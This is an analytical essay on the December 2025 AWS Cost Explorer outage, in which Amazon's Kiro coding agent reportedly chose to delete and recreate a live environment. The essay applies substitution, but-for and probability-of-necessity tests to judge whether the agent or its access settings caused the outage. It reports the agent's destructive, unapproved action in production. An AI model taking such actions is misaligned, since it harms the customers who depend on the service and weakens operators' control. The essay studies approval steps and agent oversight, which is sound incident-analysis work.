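# Was it the AI or the configuration? Counterfactual tests for the cause of an AI incident

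## The AWS Cost Explorer outage and the question it raises

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that runs commands, edits files and changes the settings of other software. Companies give agents access to systems that customers depend on, and occasionally an agent damages one of these systems. An AI incident is an event in which harm or disruption is linked to the development, use or malfunction of an AI system.

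People who agree on what happened in an incident may still disagree about its cause. The operator may point to the configuration, meaning the settings people choose around an AI system, such as its access rights, approval steps and safeguards. Others may point to what the agent did with the access it had. The answer affects the repair, since an operator who thinks access was the whole problem will narrow it and leave the agent unchanged. It also affects what incident databases count. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists have developed tests for such causal claims, and most of the tests involve working out what would have happened if a particular factor had been different.

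A small outage at Amazon in December 2025 is a useful case for trying out counterfactual tests, because Amazon and its critics agree about much of what happened but name different causes.

### The two accounts

Amazon Web Services (AWS) is Amazon's cloud division, which rents computing power, storage and software to other organisations. One of its services, Cost Explorer, shows customers what they are spending on AWS. Kiro is an AI coding agent that Amazon launched in July 2025 and sells by subscription. Amazon set a goal for 80 percent of its developers to use AI tools for coding every week, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

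TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* reports that the first public account of the outage appeared late on 19 February 2026, in a Financial Times report based on anonymous sources inside the company. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* gives the fullest summary of that report. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that AWS engineers had let Kiro make certain changes in mid-December. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and a system that customers use went down for 13 hours. An environment is the collection of servers, databases and settings that a piece of software needs to run. Deleting and rebuilding one is an ordinary way to clear a fault in a test system, but in production, the live system that serves customers, it stops the service until the rebuild is done.

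The newspaper's sources also said that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer operating them and gave them the same permissions. The engineers did not need a second person's approval before making the change, they said, as they normally would. A senior AWS employee said that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention", and called the result "small but entirely foreseeable".

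Amazon responded on 20 February in a post on its news site, attributing the interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI" and tracing it to a "misconfigured role". In cloud computing, a role is a named set of permissions, and any person or program that takes on the role can do whatever those permissions allow. Amazon had already told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", and that this made the event "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue". The company called the presence of AI tools a coincidence, arguing that any developer tool or manual action could have led to the same result.

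Amazon also stressed that the outage was limited, saying that only Cost Explorer failed, that computing, storage and databases kept running, and that no customer contacted the company about it. A spokesperson told Reuters by email, in a story carried by The Standard, that the failure was in one of AWS's two regions in mainland China. The post on Amazon's own site referred to one of 39 regions worldwide, which can also be true. Quinn (2026), a consultant who writes about AWS, objected in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* that Cost Explorer had failed for the entire China partition, a group of regions that AWS runs separately from the others. Quinn added that Kiro had used CloudFormation, the AWS service that builds and removes sets of cloud resources from a template, but cites no source for either detail.

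After the outage, AWS added what it called numerous safeguards, including mandatory peer review for production access and, according to The Decoder, staff training. The Decoder argued that the timing of these measures casts doubt on the claim of simple user error. That inference is weak, because a company would want a second reviewer after any accident in which one engineer's session could take down a live service, whether or not software had chosen the command. The new rule is decent evidence that nothing had enforced a review before, but it isn't evidence either way about the agent's role. In *Epistemological Debt*, a paper on what engineers stop understanding when AI writes their code, Ginac (2026) classes the peer review rule as a safeguard that limits risk by repairing the environment around the engineer.

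### What is agreed, disputed and unknown

The Financial Times and Amazon agree that Cost Explorer failed in a mainland China region in December 2025, that an AI tool was in use at the time, and that the engineer's access was broader than it should have been. The Financial Times reported that AWS normally required a second approval, and Amazon said it made peer review mandatory after the outage. Both statements can be true if second approval was customary but the system didn't enforce it.

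The newspaper's sources are the only basis for the reported length of the outage and for the claim that a Kiro agent deleted a production environment, though most retellings treat both as settled. Amazon called the event "brief" and gave no figure in its public statements. It denied that AI was the cause, but as TechTarget pointed out, its statement neither confirmed nor denied that the agent had deleted the environment.

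Besides the cause, it is disputed whether the December outage was the only incident. Several Amazon employees told the Financial Times about another recent one involving Amazon Q Developer, a separate AI coding assistant. Amazon's first answer seemed to accept that something had happened. Tom's Hardware's *AWS outages caused by AI coding bot blunder, report claims* quotes the company as saying "In both instances, this was user error, not AI error", and the company added that the other incident had not affected a customer-facing AWS service. In its post of 20 February, Amazon called the claim that a second event had "impacted AWS" entirely false. Yet TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* quotes an AWS spokesperson describing safeguards introduced "following these events", in the plural. These answers are consistent only if "impacted AWS" means that customers lost a service, in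 which case Amazon denied the impact but not the event.

Much of the rest is unknown because Amazon has kept its review of the December outage internal. Staff posted a postmortem within the company, according to the Financial Times, but TechRadar noted that Amazon never shared it publicly. AWS's *Why you should develop a correction of error (COE)* presents Correction of Error, the company's process for examining failures, as a standard way to analyse a system after an incident and prevent a recurrence. This lack of a public report is not unusual, since AWS commits to publishing a summary only when an issue has "broad and significant customer impact". In July 2026, the latest entry on its list was still a disruption from October 2025. Amazon does sometimes name software as a cause, and it attributed that 15-hour outage, which hit Snapchat, Fortnite and Venmo, among others, to a bug in its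 automation software.

Without the internal review, nobody outside Amazon can say:

- what the engineer asked Kiro to do, and whether the request mentioned deletion or left the method open;
- whether Kiro asked for authorization before it acted, and whether the engineer gave it;
- what other repairs were available to the agent;
- whether the misconfigured role merely allowed the deletion or also let the change skip review;
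- why the service took 13 hours to come back.

Amazon said that Kiro by default requests authorization before taking any action, and CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* took this to mean that the AI had not bypassed the engineers. But Amazon said in the same statement that users configure which actions Kiro can take, and it has not disclosed how this engineer had configured it. The public accounts therefore don't establish whether a person approved the deletion. The engineer may have clicked through a prompt, or someone may have switched the prompts off, in which case nobody approved it.

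### Permission, choice and autonomy

Amazon described the outage as "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue," presenting access and autonomy as competing explanations. Whether they compete depends on how "access control" and "autonomy" are defined.

Permissions are the part of the configuration that determines which actions a system can technically carry out. A choice is the system's selection of an available action that no person specified. A choice in this sense need not involve intention or awareness, so a chess program makes choices. Autonomy is the degree to which a system selects its own means or goals without a person specifying or approving them.

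An agent's permissions and its autonomy can vary separately. An agent that could delete every server in a region, but must ask a person before each command, has wide permissions and little autonomy. One that works unsupervised all night in a sealed test system has a lot of autonomy but almost no permission to do harm. According to the Financial Times, Kiro had plenty of both in December. An outage can be both an access control issue and an autonomy issue, so evidence that this one was an access control issue does not establish Amazon's claim that it was not an autonomy issue.

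A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened if some stated thing had been different, for example that Cost Explorer would have stayed up if a colleague had reviewed the change. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so support for the claim has to come from knowledge of how the system works, from similar cases, or from running something like the event again. A factual cause is something that contributed to an outcome, whether or not anyone is to blame for it, and an outcome normally has many factual causes.

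### Three questions inside one argument

The public argument over the outage treats three questions as one: whether an AI was involved, whether its choice was a cause, and which cause an incident record should name.

Involvement is the easiest to establish. Amazon accepts that AI tools were involved in December, but that doesn't show that they caused the outage. Whether the agent's choice was a factual cause is harder to establish, because it depends on what would have happened without that choice. The third question arises only once the factual causes are known, since a headline or a database field often has room for just one of them. Picking which one to call "the" cause is known as cause selection, and it depends partly on what the record is for. A security team may want to list the access setting it can fix tomorrow, while a researcher counting agent failures needs to know that an agent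 was choosing the commands. For this outage, the classifications in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) and the OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026) both point to the AI.

A second dispute, three weeks after the first, shows how easily an answer to one of these questions can be mistaken for an answer to another. In early March 2026, Amazon's retail site, which is separate from AWS, had several outages in a week, one of them lasting about six hours. Press reports again connected them to AI. In a second published correction, Amazon said that only one of the incidents had involved AI tools, none had involved AI-written code, and in the one case "the cause was unrelated to AI". It then said that, in that case, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

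On that description the AI was involved, and its advice looks very much like a factual cause, since the engineer acted on it. "Unrelated" makes sense only as an answer to the question of which cause to single out. Amazon chose the weakness in its systems that let one team's error spread further than it should have, then wrote as if there were no other causes. According to Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, the Financial Times saw two versions of a paper prepared for an internal meeting on the outages. The earlier version did list "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a run of incidents, but someone removed the reference before the meeting.

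None of the three questions is about blame or liability. Blame is the judgement that someone acted wrongly, and liability is a legal duty to answer for harm. The phrase "user error" both names a cause and finds fault. The engineer in December may have followed normal practice with a role that somebody else had set up. If so, the engineer was a factual cause of the outage but did nothing wrong. Few people would blame software, but it can also be a factual cause, much as a cracked pipe can cause a flood. AWS's guidance for its customers, *REL12-BP02 Perform post-incident analysis*, similarly recommends looking for root causes and contributing factors, and learning from them "rather than assigning blame".

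Much of the criticism of Amazon has been about blame. Quinn accused the company of sacrificing its engineers' reputations to protect a product. Whether that accusation is fair doesn't depend only on whether the access setting was the sole cause of the outage or the agent's choice was a cause too.

### A model with three conditions

The tests are easier to compare on a simplified version of the outage. Let *B* stand for "the access is broad enough to permit deletion of the production environment", *D* for "the agent chooses deletion", and *N* for "no second person reviews the change". Let *O* be the outage. Then, with ∧ read as "and",

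*O* = *B* ∧ *D* ∧ *N*

The outage occurs if, and only if, all three conditions hold, so just one of the eight possible combinations produces it. According to the Financial Times account, AWS had that combination in December. In its statements, Amazon concedes *B*, more or less implies *N*, and does not confirm *D*. Kyler Middleton, a software engineer at the healthcare company Veradigm, combined the first and third conditions in a comment to TechTarget: "AI or not, that likely shouldn't have that much access without peer review."

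The model simplifies the public accounts, sometimes heavily. In it, review always stops the deletion, though a tired colleague might have approved it. Access and review are separate variables, though one misconfigured role may have set both. The model leaves out the engineer's decision to give Kiro the task, any prompt the engineer accepted, and other routes to the outage, such as an engineer typing the same command by hand. It includes only whether an outage happened, so a five-minute rebuild counts the same as a 13-hour one. An agent can choose only among actions open to it, so *D* without *B* must mean that the agent issued the command and the system refused it.

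There are four competing positions on what such a model implies about the cause. On the substitution view, which Amazon's reply relies on, the AI was not the cause if a person or another tool with the same access would have caused the same outage. Under the but-for test, the agent's choice was a cause if the outage would not have happened without it. Under the NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test, the choice was a cause if it was a necessary element of some set of actual conditions sufficient for the outage. On the joint-causation view, the permission and the choice produced the outage together, and neither would have produced it alone.

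## The substitution test: would another actor have done the same?

The substitution test turns Amazon's defence into a procedure. An investigator replaces the AI with a person or another tool, keeps the configuration the same, and works out whether the harm would still have occurred. If so, the investigator attributes the failure to the configuration.

### The case for comparing actors

The comparison works like a controlled experiment in which only the actor changes, so it can isolate what is specific to AI. Suppose a company keeps a password with deletion rights in a shared folder. In March a trainee uses it and wipes a customer database. A clean-up script does the same in June, and an AI agent does so in September. Someone who files the first two events under "access" and the third under "AI" will miss that all three have the same explanation. If the editors of an incident database did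 this routinely, they would record many ordinary accidents as AI incidents. Their totals would rise with the use of AI, even if AI were no more error-prone than other actors.

The comparison also helps identify repairs that protect against every actor. Removing the password from the folder stops the trainee, the script, the agent and any agent the company buys later, while retraining the agent stops only that agent. The mandatory peer review that Amazon introduced is a similar repair, since it applies to anyone who wants production access.

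Safety researchers have long preferred such repairs. Reason (2000), a psychologist who studied human error, distinguished in the *BMJ* between a person approach, which blames individuals for forgetfulness or inattention, and a system approach, which looks at the conditions people work under and builds defences against their errors. Amazon's statement combines the two, attributing the incident to "user error" as the person approach would, but also to "misconfigured access controls", which is a system diagnosis.

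Settings are also easier to check than tendencies. An engineer can read a role's permissions, change them and confirm the change, but nobody can list what an agent will choose in every situation. Limiting the dangerous actions may also interfere little with an agent's work. Somarouthu (2026), in *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents*, described an agent that Amazon's Kiro team uses to diagnose faults in its own service. Of the agent's calls to other software, 96.9 percent only read data, and the team can put a control in front of the rest. Controls would interfere more with an agent that carries out repairs, because it would need to change things more often.

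### Where the test comes from

Accident investigators made this comparison long before AI agents existed. Reason (1997), in *Engineering a Safety Culture*, credits it to Neil Johnston, whose 1995 article in the magazine *Flight Deck* dealt with blame and punishment in managing risk. The investigator imagines replacing the person who made the error with someone from the same field who has comparable qualifications and experience, then asks whether the substitute would probably have acted differently, given how events unfolded and how they looked at the time. If not, Johnston concluded, blame serves only to hide the faults in the system and "blame one of the victims". Reason suggested similarly asking the person's colleagues whether they could be sure that they would not have made the same kind of mistake.

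Reason built the test into a decision tree for grading unsafe acts. An investigator applies it after determining whether the person meant to do damage, had taken drugs or alcohol, or had knowingly broken workable safety procedures. The tree assumes that the act contributed to the accident, so passing the test means only that the error was probably blameless. Amazon instead uses the comparison to deny that the AI was a cause at all.

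Failing the test doesn't settle much either. Reason's example is the technician who miswired a signal box and contributed to the Clapham Junction rail disaster. The technician fails the test because a properly trained one would have wired the box differently. But this technician was hardworking and largely self-taught, and had picked up bad habits because nobody provided adequate training or supervision. The official inquiry found that the underlying problem was in the system. Similarly, if Kiro deleted an environment that no AWS engineer would have deleted, the cause might still be how its developers trained it or what AWS had told it about the environment.

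*The Reasonable Computer* (Abbott, 2018) proposes a related comparison for machines. Courts judge most injuries caused by people under negligence, which requires unreasonable conduct, but hold suppliers strictly liable for injuries caused by machines, however careful the supplier was. Abbott thinks this discourages automation even where it would save lives. Under the proposal, if a supplier proves that an autonomous computer is safer on average than a reasonable person, the supplier would face only the negligence standard, and the court would examine the computer's act much as it would a person's.

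The proposal covers only tasks that a person could reasonably do. For example, a human driver can replace a taxi's driving software but not its engine. The supplier's figures must also be accurate. If a carmaker predicted one death every 200 million miles and plaintiffs showed that the real figure was one every 50 million, Abbott would return the carmaker to strict liability.

Abbott's comparison determines which legal standard applies and whether conduct met it, but not whether the computer caused the injury, which Abbott takes as given. So the test's respectable history in accident investigation and legal scholarship doesn't support using it as a test of factual causation.

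### Could, would, and as often

Someone who says that another actor would have caused the same outage may mean one of three things:

- another actor *could* have caused it;
- another actor probably *would* have caused it on this occasion;
- other actors cause such outages *as often* as the AI does.

When access is too broad, the claim that another actor "could" have done the same is almost automatically true, because anyone who takes on a role that permits deletion can delete. In the three-condition model, this claim only restates *B*, that the access was broad enough, and gives no information about *D*, the agent's choice to delete.

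The "would" claim is that, on one particular job in mid-December, a substitute with the same request, the same fault to fix and the same information would probably also have deleted the environment and rebuilt it. This is Johnston's question, and Amazon could investigate it by giving the original task to a dozen engineers and recording which repair each of them picks. The engineers must never have heard of the outage, because deletion looks much worse to someone who knows that it took the service down for 13 hours, as the Financial Times reported.

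To show that other actors cause outages as often, Amazon would need records of many jobs, with counts of both outages and tasks. The comparison also depends on whether outages are counted per task or per year. Suppose people and agents each cause five outages per 10,000 tasks, but people do 10,000 tasks a year and agents do 200,000. The agents are as safe as the people per task, but they cause 100 outages a year while the people cause five.

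Either the "would" claim or the "as often" claim can be true without the other. An engineer who is generally far more careful than the agent might still have deleted this environment, perhaps because the team's instructions recommended it. And two actors with identical long-run records may fail on completely different jobs.

Amazon's statement supports only the claim that another actor could have done the same, not that one would have. Amazon called the misconfigured role an issue that "could occur with any developer tool", with or without AI, or when someone works by hand. A few lines later it wrote that incidents involving such access controls "can occur" with any tool. On a strict reading, the "issue" may be the misconfigured role rather than the deletion, in which case the first sentence means only that people can misconfigure roles whatever tools they use. Amazon doesn't estimate in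 either sentence what an engineer would have done in December.

The company nevertheless went further and called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence, CRN reported. That is true only if the outage was about as likely without the AI, and showing that it could have happened without the AI doesn't establish that.

Amazon told the Financial Times that it knew of no evidence of a higher error rate when engineers use AI tools. This bears on the "as often" claim, but Amazon gave no figures, and the statement's weight depends on whether anyone had looked for such evidence. A company can't find it without recording which changes an agent made.

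After the retail outages of March 2026, Amazon counted a single AI-related incident, according to Fortune (2026). Nobody can turn that count into a rate without knowing what share of all changes involved AI. One AI-related incident in four, for example, would be reassuring if AI tools were used in half of all changes, but worrying if they were used in a twentieth. Four incidents would also be far too few to estimate a rate from.

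### Choosing the substitute

The answer also depends on who or what replaces the AI. Amazon's phrase "any developer tool or manual action" covers a wide range of substitutes, and they would not all have behaved the same way.

A novice with broad access might well delete a live environment, having learned on test systems that a rebuild clears most faults. An expert who knows that customers depend on the environment would probably look for a smaller repair. The agent therefore looks reckless compared with the expert but not with the novice. Reason's requirement of comparable qualifications rules out the novice if AWS would never have given a novice this job. The requirement is harder to apply to software, which has no career history. One reasonable approach is to compare the agent with whoever would otherwise have done the work, which for the AWS outage is the engineer who was operating Kiro,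 working by hand.

A fixed script is a poor substitute for the agent in this test. It will delete and recreate the environment every time if it contains that instruction and never if it doesn't, so whoever picks the script also picks the result. A script also makes no choice in the sense that matters here, because its author specified the action beforehand. Comparing Kiro with a script that deletes environments therefore leaves out the point in dispute, which is whether it mattered that the agent itself chose deletion.

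Replacing the model inside the agent with another one answers a narrower question. If most models would have deleted the environment, the particular model was not the problem, but AI agents in general might be. Kiro's underlying model also varies. By August 2026 it was running on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and several other developers, according to Somarouthu. Researchers can test model swaps experimentally, which is harder to do with people.

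The right substitute may also change over time. Abbott expected computers to eventually become safer than people, and proposed that courts should then judge people by what a computer would have done and, later, judge computers against other computers. An agent that performs as well as a person would pass today but could fail in ten years without having changed.

Keeping the configuration fixed while changing the actor is also hard. If second approval at AWS was customary but not enforced by the system, an engineer working by hand might have sought it, and a colleague might have stopped the deletion. Changing the actor would then have changed *N*, the lack of review, as well as *D*. An investigator has to decide whether the lack of review was part of the configuration, and so would also apply to the substitute, or resulted from giving the job to an agent. The verdict could depend on this question,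 which the public accounts don't settle.

### From outage rates to a single outage

If Amazon did have good rates for agents and people, how much would they show about one outage? The computer scientist Judea Pearl defined the probability of necessity (PN) for questions like this. It is the probability that an effect would not have occurred without a certain cause, given that both occurred. *Probabilities of causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2000) works out how much data can reveal about PN.

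For the substitution test, "without the cause" has to mean that a person does the task with the same access. It doesn't mean that nobody does the task. So

PN = P(no outage if a person had done the task | the AI did the task and an outage occurred)

where the bar means "given that". A PN of 100 percent means that a person would certainly have avoided the outage, and a PN of zero means that the outage would have happened with a person too.

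Take some invented rates. Under broad access, the AI causes 50 outages per 10,000 tasks and a person causes 5. The excess fraction is the share of the AI's outages above the number that a person would have caused:

(50 − 5) / 50 = 45 / 50 = 90%

Epidemiologists use the same calculation to estimate how much of the disease among smokers is due to smoking. Tian and Pearl showed that it takes two assumptions to conclude from this calculation that there is a 90 percent chance that any one of the AI's outages would not have happened if a person had done the work.

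One assumption is that there is no confounding, which here means that the AI's tasks are no riskier or safer than those given to people. Suppose that engineers hand the agent their messiest repairs, and that people would have caused 40 outages per 10,000 on those same repairs. The true excess is then 10 of the agent's 50 outages per 10,000, or 20 percent, though the estimate from the company's logs is still 90 percent. Assigning tasks at random would remove the problem.

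The other assumption, monotonicity, is that if a person would have caused an outage on a task, the AI would have caused one too. This is hard to believe for agents and engineers. An agent doesn't get tired at the end of a night shift or type the wrong server name because two look alike, so it will presumably get some jobs right that a person would get wrong.

Without monotonicity, the answer depends on how much the two sets of failures overlap. Each row below is an invented set of 10,000 tasks with no confounding.

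| Outages if the AI does every task | Outages if a person does every task | Tasks on which both would cause an outage | PN for an AI outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 5 | 90% |
| 50 | 5 | 0 | 100% |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 0% |
| 5 | 5 | 2 | 60% |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 100% |

With rates of 50 and 5, at most five of the AI's outages can be ones that a person would also have caused. PN is therefore at least 90 percent, and it rises to 100 if the person's failures all fall on other tasks. With *a* for the AI's outage rate and *p* for the person's, the general bounds are

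max(0, *a* − *p*) / *a* ≤ PN ≤ min(*a*, 1 − *p*) / *a*

Epidemiologists derived these bounds before Tian and Pearl did. Judges have often treated a doubled risk as enough for legal responsibility because, without confounding, a cause that at least doubles the risk must have a PN of at least one half. In the invented example, the risk is ten times as high.

When the two rates are equal, the lower bound is zero and the upper bound is 100 percent, so we can't learn anything about a particular outage from the rates alone. The last three rows of the table have identical rates, but a person would have caused all of the AI's outages in one row and none of them in another. Even if Amazon proved that its agents and engineers cause outages equally often, it would still need monotonicity or direct evidence about the December job to show that the outage would have happened anyway.

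Tian and Pearl give an example with nearly equal rates, an imaginary lawsuit over a drug. In a randomised trial, 16 patients per 1,000 die with the drug and 14 per 1,000 without it. The excess fraction is 2 out of 16, or 12.5 percent, which seems to favour the manufacturer. But in records of patients who decided for themselves, 2 of the 1,000 who chose the drug died, as did 28 of the 1,000 who declined it. According to the trial, 28 of these 2,000 people would have died if nobody had taken the drug. The 28 deaths among those who declined it account for all of these. So, leaving sampling error aside, nobody who chose the drug would have died without it. The drug was responsible for both deaths in that group, and PN is 100 percent.

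The same could happen with agents. If engineers give an agent only routine jobs that they would have handled safely themselves, they would have avoided every outage it causes, even if the agent and the engineers have almost the same outage rate in a trial on random tasks.

A more basic worry is that rates may not settle individual cases. Rubinstein, Cuellar and Malinsky (2024), in *Mediated probabilities of causation*, point out that an average effect can show that a herbicide is harmful in general without showing how likely it is that the herbicide caused one person's cancer. The statisticians David Freedman and Philip Stark argued that the relevant group for a particular plaintiff is people who share that plaintiff's characteristics. Tian and Pearl reply that, taken far enough, this leaves a group of one and a probability of either zero or one. They recommend using the most specific features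 for which there are reliable data. For the AWS outage, that might mean looking at repairs to live services by agents with unrestricted access, a much better comparison group than all coding tasks but a much smaller one.

### The driver on the icy bend

Even when we are confident that another actor would have done the same, one can object that the original actor was still a cause. Suppose a driver skids on black ice at a bend and hits a wall. Nearly anyone would have skidded there, and the council should have gritted the road, but the driver was still a cause of the crash because they drove the car onto the ice. Showing that the driver was replaceable doesn't show that they contributed nothing. The substitute driver is also imaginary. If a second car had really been about to hit the same wall, there would have been a real backup cause, which is a harder problem.

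I think this objection succeeds against the substitution test as a test of factual causation, and applying the same reasoning to the other factors makes the objection stronger.

If most companies give their engineers' tools equally broad access, the outage would still have happened with another company's access settings in place of AWS's. The substitution test would then rule out the configuration as a cause too, along with anything else that is common.

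The reasoning also undermines Amazon's "user error" label. If any manual action could have produced the outage, another engineer with the same role might have caused it too. The more likely it is that another engineer would have, the more Johnston's test counts against blaming the engineer involved. In that case, if anyone made a user error, it was whoever misconfigured the role.

Defenders of the test can reply that its purpose is to guide prevention. Nobody fixes an icy bend by replacing one driver with another, and a company that has just lost a service for hours wants to know what to change. This reply is fair, and it is the best reason to keep using the test. But defenders who make it are no longer claiming that the AI was not a cause. They are claiming that a particular repair would do the most good.

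That claim needs rates too. In the earlier invented example, the AI causes 50 outages per 10,000 tasks and a person causes 5. If peer review catches nine out of ten dangerous changes, whoever makes them, adding it cuts the AI's outages from 50 to 5. Giving the work back to people without review has the same effect, and doing both cuts outages to 0.5. A manager who knows only that a person *could* cause the same outage can't compare these options, and might never consider giving the work back to people.

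Prevention also requires a different probability, which Tian and Pearl call the probability of sufficiency. Here it is the chance that a task a person completed safely would have ended in an outage if the AI had done it. Assuming monotonicity and no confounding, the invented rates put it at 0.0045 / 0.9995, or about 0.45 percent. A person would have avoided 90 percent of the AI's outages, but moving a safe task from a person to the AI would cause an outage less than once in 200 times. An investigator looking back at an outage needs the 90 percent figure, while a manager deciding whether to give agents more work needs the 0.45 percent figure, along with the number of tasks and the cost of each outage.

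Some repairs make sense only because the actor is an AI. On 1 December 2026 AWS previewed Greenlight, a service that lets customers set rules for their agents and uses mathematical logic to prove that the agents will stay within them, according to *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (Wheatley, 2026). AWS also previewed separate identities for individual agents, as described in *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (KBY Technologies, 2026). The Financial Times's sources had described a different arrangement, in which an AI tool had the same permissions as its engineer.

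Neither product is evidence about what happened in December 2025, and AWS has a commercial reason to sell controls for agents. But both products change the configuration to account for how agents choose. A company can therefore accept that changing the access settings is the best fix and still think that the agent's choice helped cause the outage.

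## The but-for test: would the harm have happened otherwise?

Under the but-for test, a factor is a cause if the harm would not have occurred without it. The investigator changes one thing, such as the agent's choice to delete, and works out what would have followed, rather than putting another actor in the agent's place. By this test, the driver on the icy bend was a cause of the crash, even if everyone else would have skidded there too.

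### Why courts start here

Courts in England, the United States and many other countries start from this test when they decide whether someone's conduct caused an injury. A standard teaching example is *Barnett v Chelsea and Kensington Hospital*, an English case from the 1960s. Three night watchmen came to a hospital vomiting after drinking tea. The duty doctor sent them home without examining them, and one died a few hours later of arsenic poisoning. The judge found that the doctor was at fault for not examining the man, but that this failure did not cause the death, because treatment would have come too late to save him.

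The test works the same way for a person, a setting or a program, so nobody has to decide beforehand which kinds of thing can be causes. It also helps identify possible repairs, because removing a but-for cause of an outage would have prevented it on that occasion.

Investigators are often unsure what would have happened, so the but-for test becomes an estimate of the probability that the harm would have been avoided without the suspected cause. Tian and Pearl studied this as the probability of necessity. Civil courts usually ask only whether the harm would more likely than not have been avoided.

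### CSET's two counterfactuals

*Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) includes a but-for test in its framework for recording AI incidents. Hoffmann and Frase worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), whose staff had spent a year annotating about 100 entries in the AI Incident Database. The framework counts an event as an AI harm only if a person, place or thing suffered or risked harm, an AI system was present, and the harm is directly linked to that system's behaviour.

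The link between an AI system and a harm is direct if the harmed entity would have escaped the harm "had the system not been involved or behaved in a different way". The system does not have to be the only cause. This definition covers two counterfactuals, one in which the system is absent and one in which it is present but behaves differently, and the harm may occur in one but not the other.

Suppose a hospital uses AI to read scans that its staff have no time to look at, and the AI misses a tumour. If it had flagged the tumour, the patient would have had treatment. If the hospital had never bought the AI, nobody would have read the scan, and the patient would be just as ill. Only the counterfactual about behaviour makes the AI a cause here. Now suppose a company opens a network port to install a coding agent, and an intruder gets in through the port before the agent has done anything. The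 port would have stayed closed without the agent, but the agent could not have kept the intruder out by behaving differently.

Both cases are AI harms if the "or" in the definition means that either counterfactual is enough, but neither is if both counterfactuals must hold. The paper's glossary suggests a third reading, because it mentions only the AI's behaviour and adds that being part of a system that caused harm is not sufficient. This reading would include the missed tumour and exclude the open port, which seems the most sensible result for a record of what AI systems do.

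In the AWS outage, removing Kiro could mean either of two things. If nobody does the job, nobody deletes the environment, although the original fault remains. If the engineer does the job by hand, we are back at the substitution test, and we lack evidence about what an engineer would have chosen. Amazon's remark that any developer tool or manual action could have led to the same result applies only to the second case.

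The counterfactual about behaviour keeps Kiro, its access and the request the same, but changes the repair it chose. Amazon has not said publicly whether Cost Explorer would have stayed up in that case.

### Testing the three conditions

In the three-condition model, the outage happens if the access is broad enough to permit deletion (*B*), the agent chooses deletion (*D*) and no second person reviews the change (*N*). The but-for test changes one condition at a time and keeps the other two fixed.

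| What changes | *B* | *D* | *N* | Outage? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | true | true | true | yes |
| The agent chooses another repair | true | false | true | no |
| The access is too narrow for deletion | false | true | true | no |
| A colleague reviews the change | true | true | false | no |

Each of the three changes prevents the outage, so the broad access, the agent's choice and the missing review were all but-for causes.

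Under this test, "user error, not AI" is a false choice. Amazon may be completely right that the misconfigured role caused the outage, but the agent's choice may also have been a cause. Narrower access would have made a difference only because someone or something tried to delete the environment. If nobody had tried, Cost Explorer would have kept running despite the misconfigured role.

The result for *D* holds only if the Financial Times's sources are right that Kiro chose to delete and recreate the environment. If the engineer had told Kiro to do that, the agent would have made no choice in the sense used here, and the engineer's instruction would replace *D*. Kiro would still have been part of the causal chain, since it ran the command, but it would be wrong to record the event as an agent's bad decision.

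It may also be impossible to change *B* and *N* separately. If one misconfigured role both permitted the deletion and let the change skip review, correcting the role would have changed both conditions. The correction would have prevented the outage, but an investigator couldn't say whether removing the permission or requiring review had prevented it. The model also assumes that nothing else would have caused the same damage. If something else would have, the but-for test can miss a real cause. The public accounts mention no such second threat.

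### Present but not a cause

An AI system can be involved in an accident without causing it. Hoffmann and Frase give the example of a driverless metro train that ran into a wall in Delhi in 2017. The train used AI, but it crashed because staff had not applied the brakes after a maintenance check. It would presumably have hit the wall with conventional controls too, so they do not count the crash as an AI harm. They do count the death of a pedestrian hit by a self-driving Uber car in Arizona in 2018, because the car's AI had trouble classifying jaywalkers as pedestrians and recognised this one late.

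As the Financial Times's sources described it, the AWS outage was much closer to the Uber crash than to the Delhi crash, because the software's own output was part of the sequence that ended in harm. The outage would have resembled the Delhi crash if Kiro had been open in one window while the engineer typed the deletion command in another. In that case, Amazon could fairly call the AI tool's involvement a coincidence.

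The Delhi verdict rests on an unstated assumption. Hoffmann and Frase evidently treat the brakes as the staff's job at that moment. But a driverless train might be able to sense that it is rolling and brake by itself. If that counts as behaving "in a different way", the AI's failure to brake was a but-for cause. The assumption is reasonable, but it makes the causal test depend on a view about who was supposed to do what.

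Their framework still links a harm to the AI when people operate the system wrongly or misuse it on purpose. One example is deepfake pornography, where the software does what its user wants and the user is plainly to blame. An operator using this framework could not remove an incident from the record just by showing that it involved user error.

### The draft EU rule

The European Commission has proposed a but-for test with a narrower scope, for use under the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on AI. Article 73 of the Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that companies use to screen job applicants, to report serious incidents to the authorities. The provider is usually the company that developed the system.

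The reporting deadline depends partly on causation. The provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and at most 15 days after learning of the incident. If someone has died, it must report as soon as it suspects a causal link, and within 10 days. It must report serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days.

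The AI Act doesn't define a causal link, but paragraph 13 of the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* does. Under that definition, an incident or malfunction is a cause if "the harm in its concrete form" would not have happened without it. A system malfunctions when it doesn't perform as intended or as its provider stated. The counterfactual is therefore one in which the AI is present and works properly, which is close to CSET's second counterfactual.

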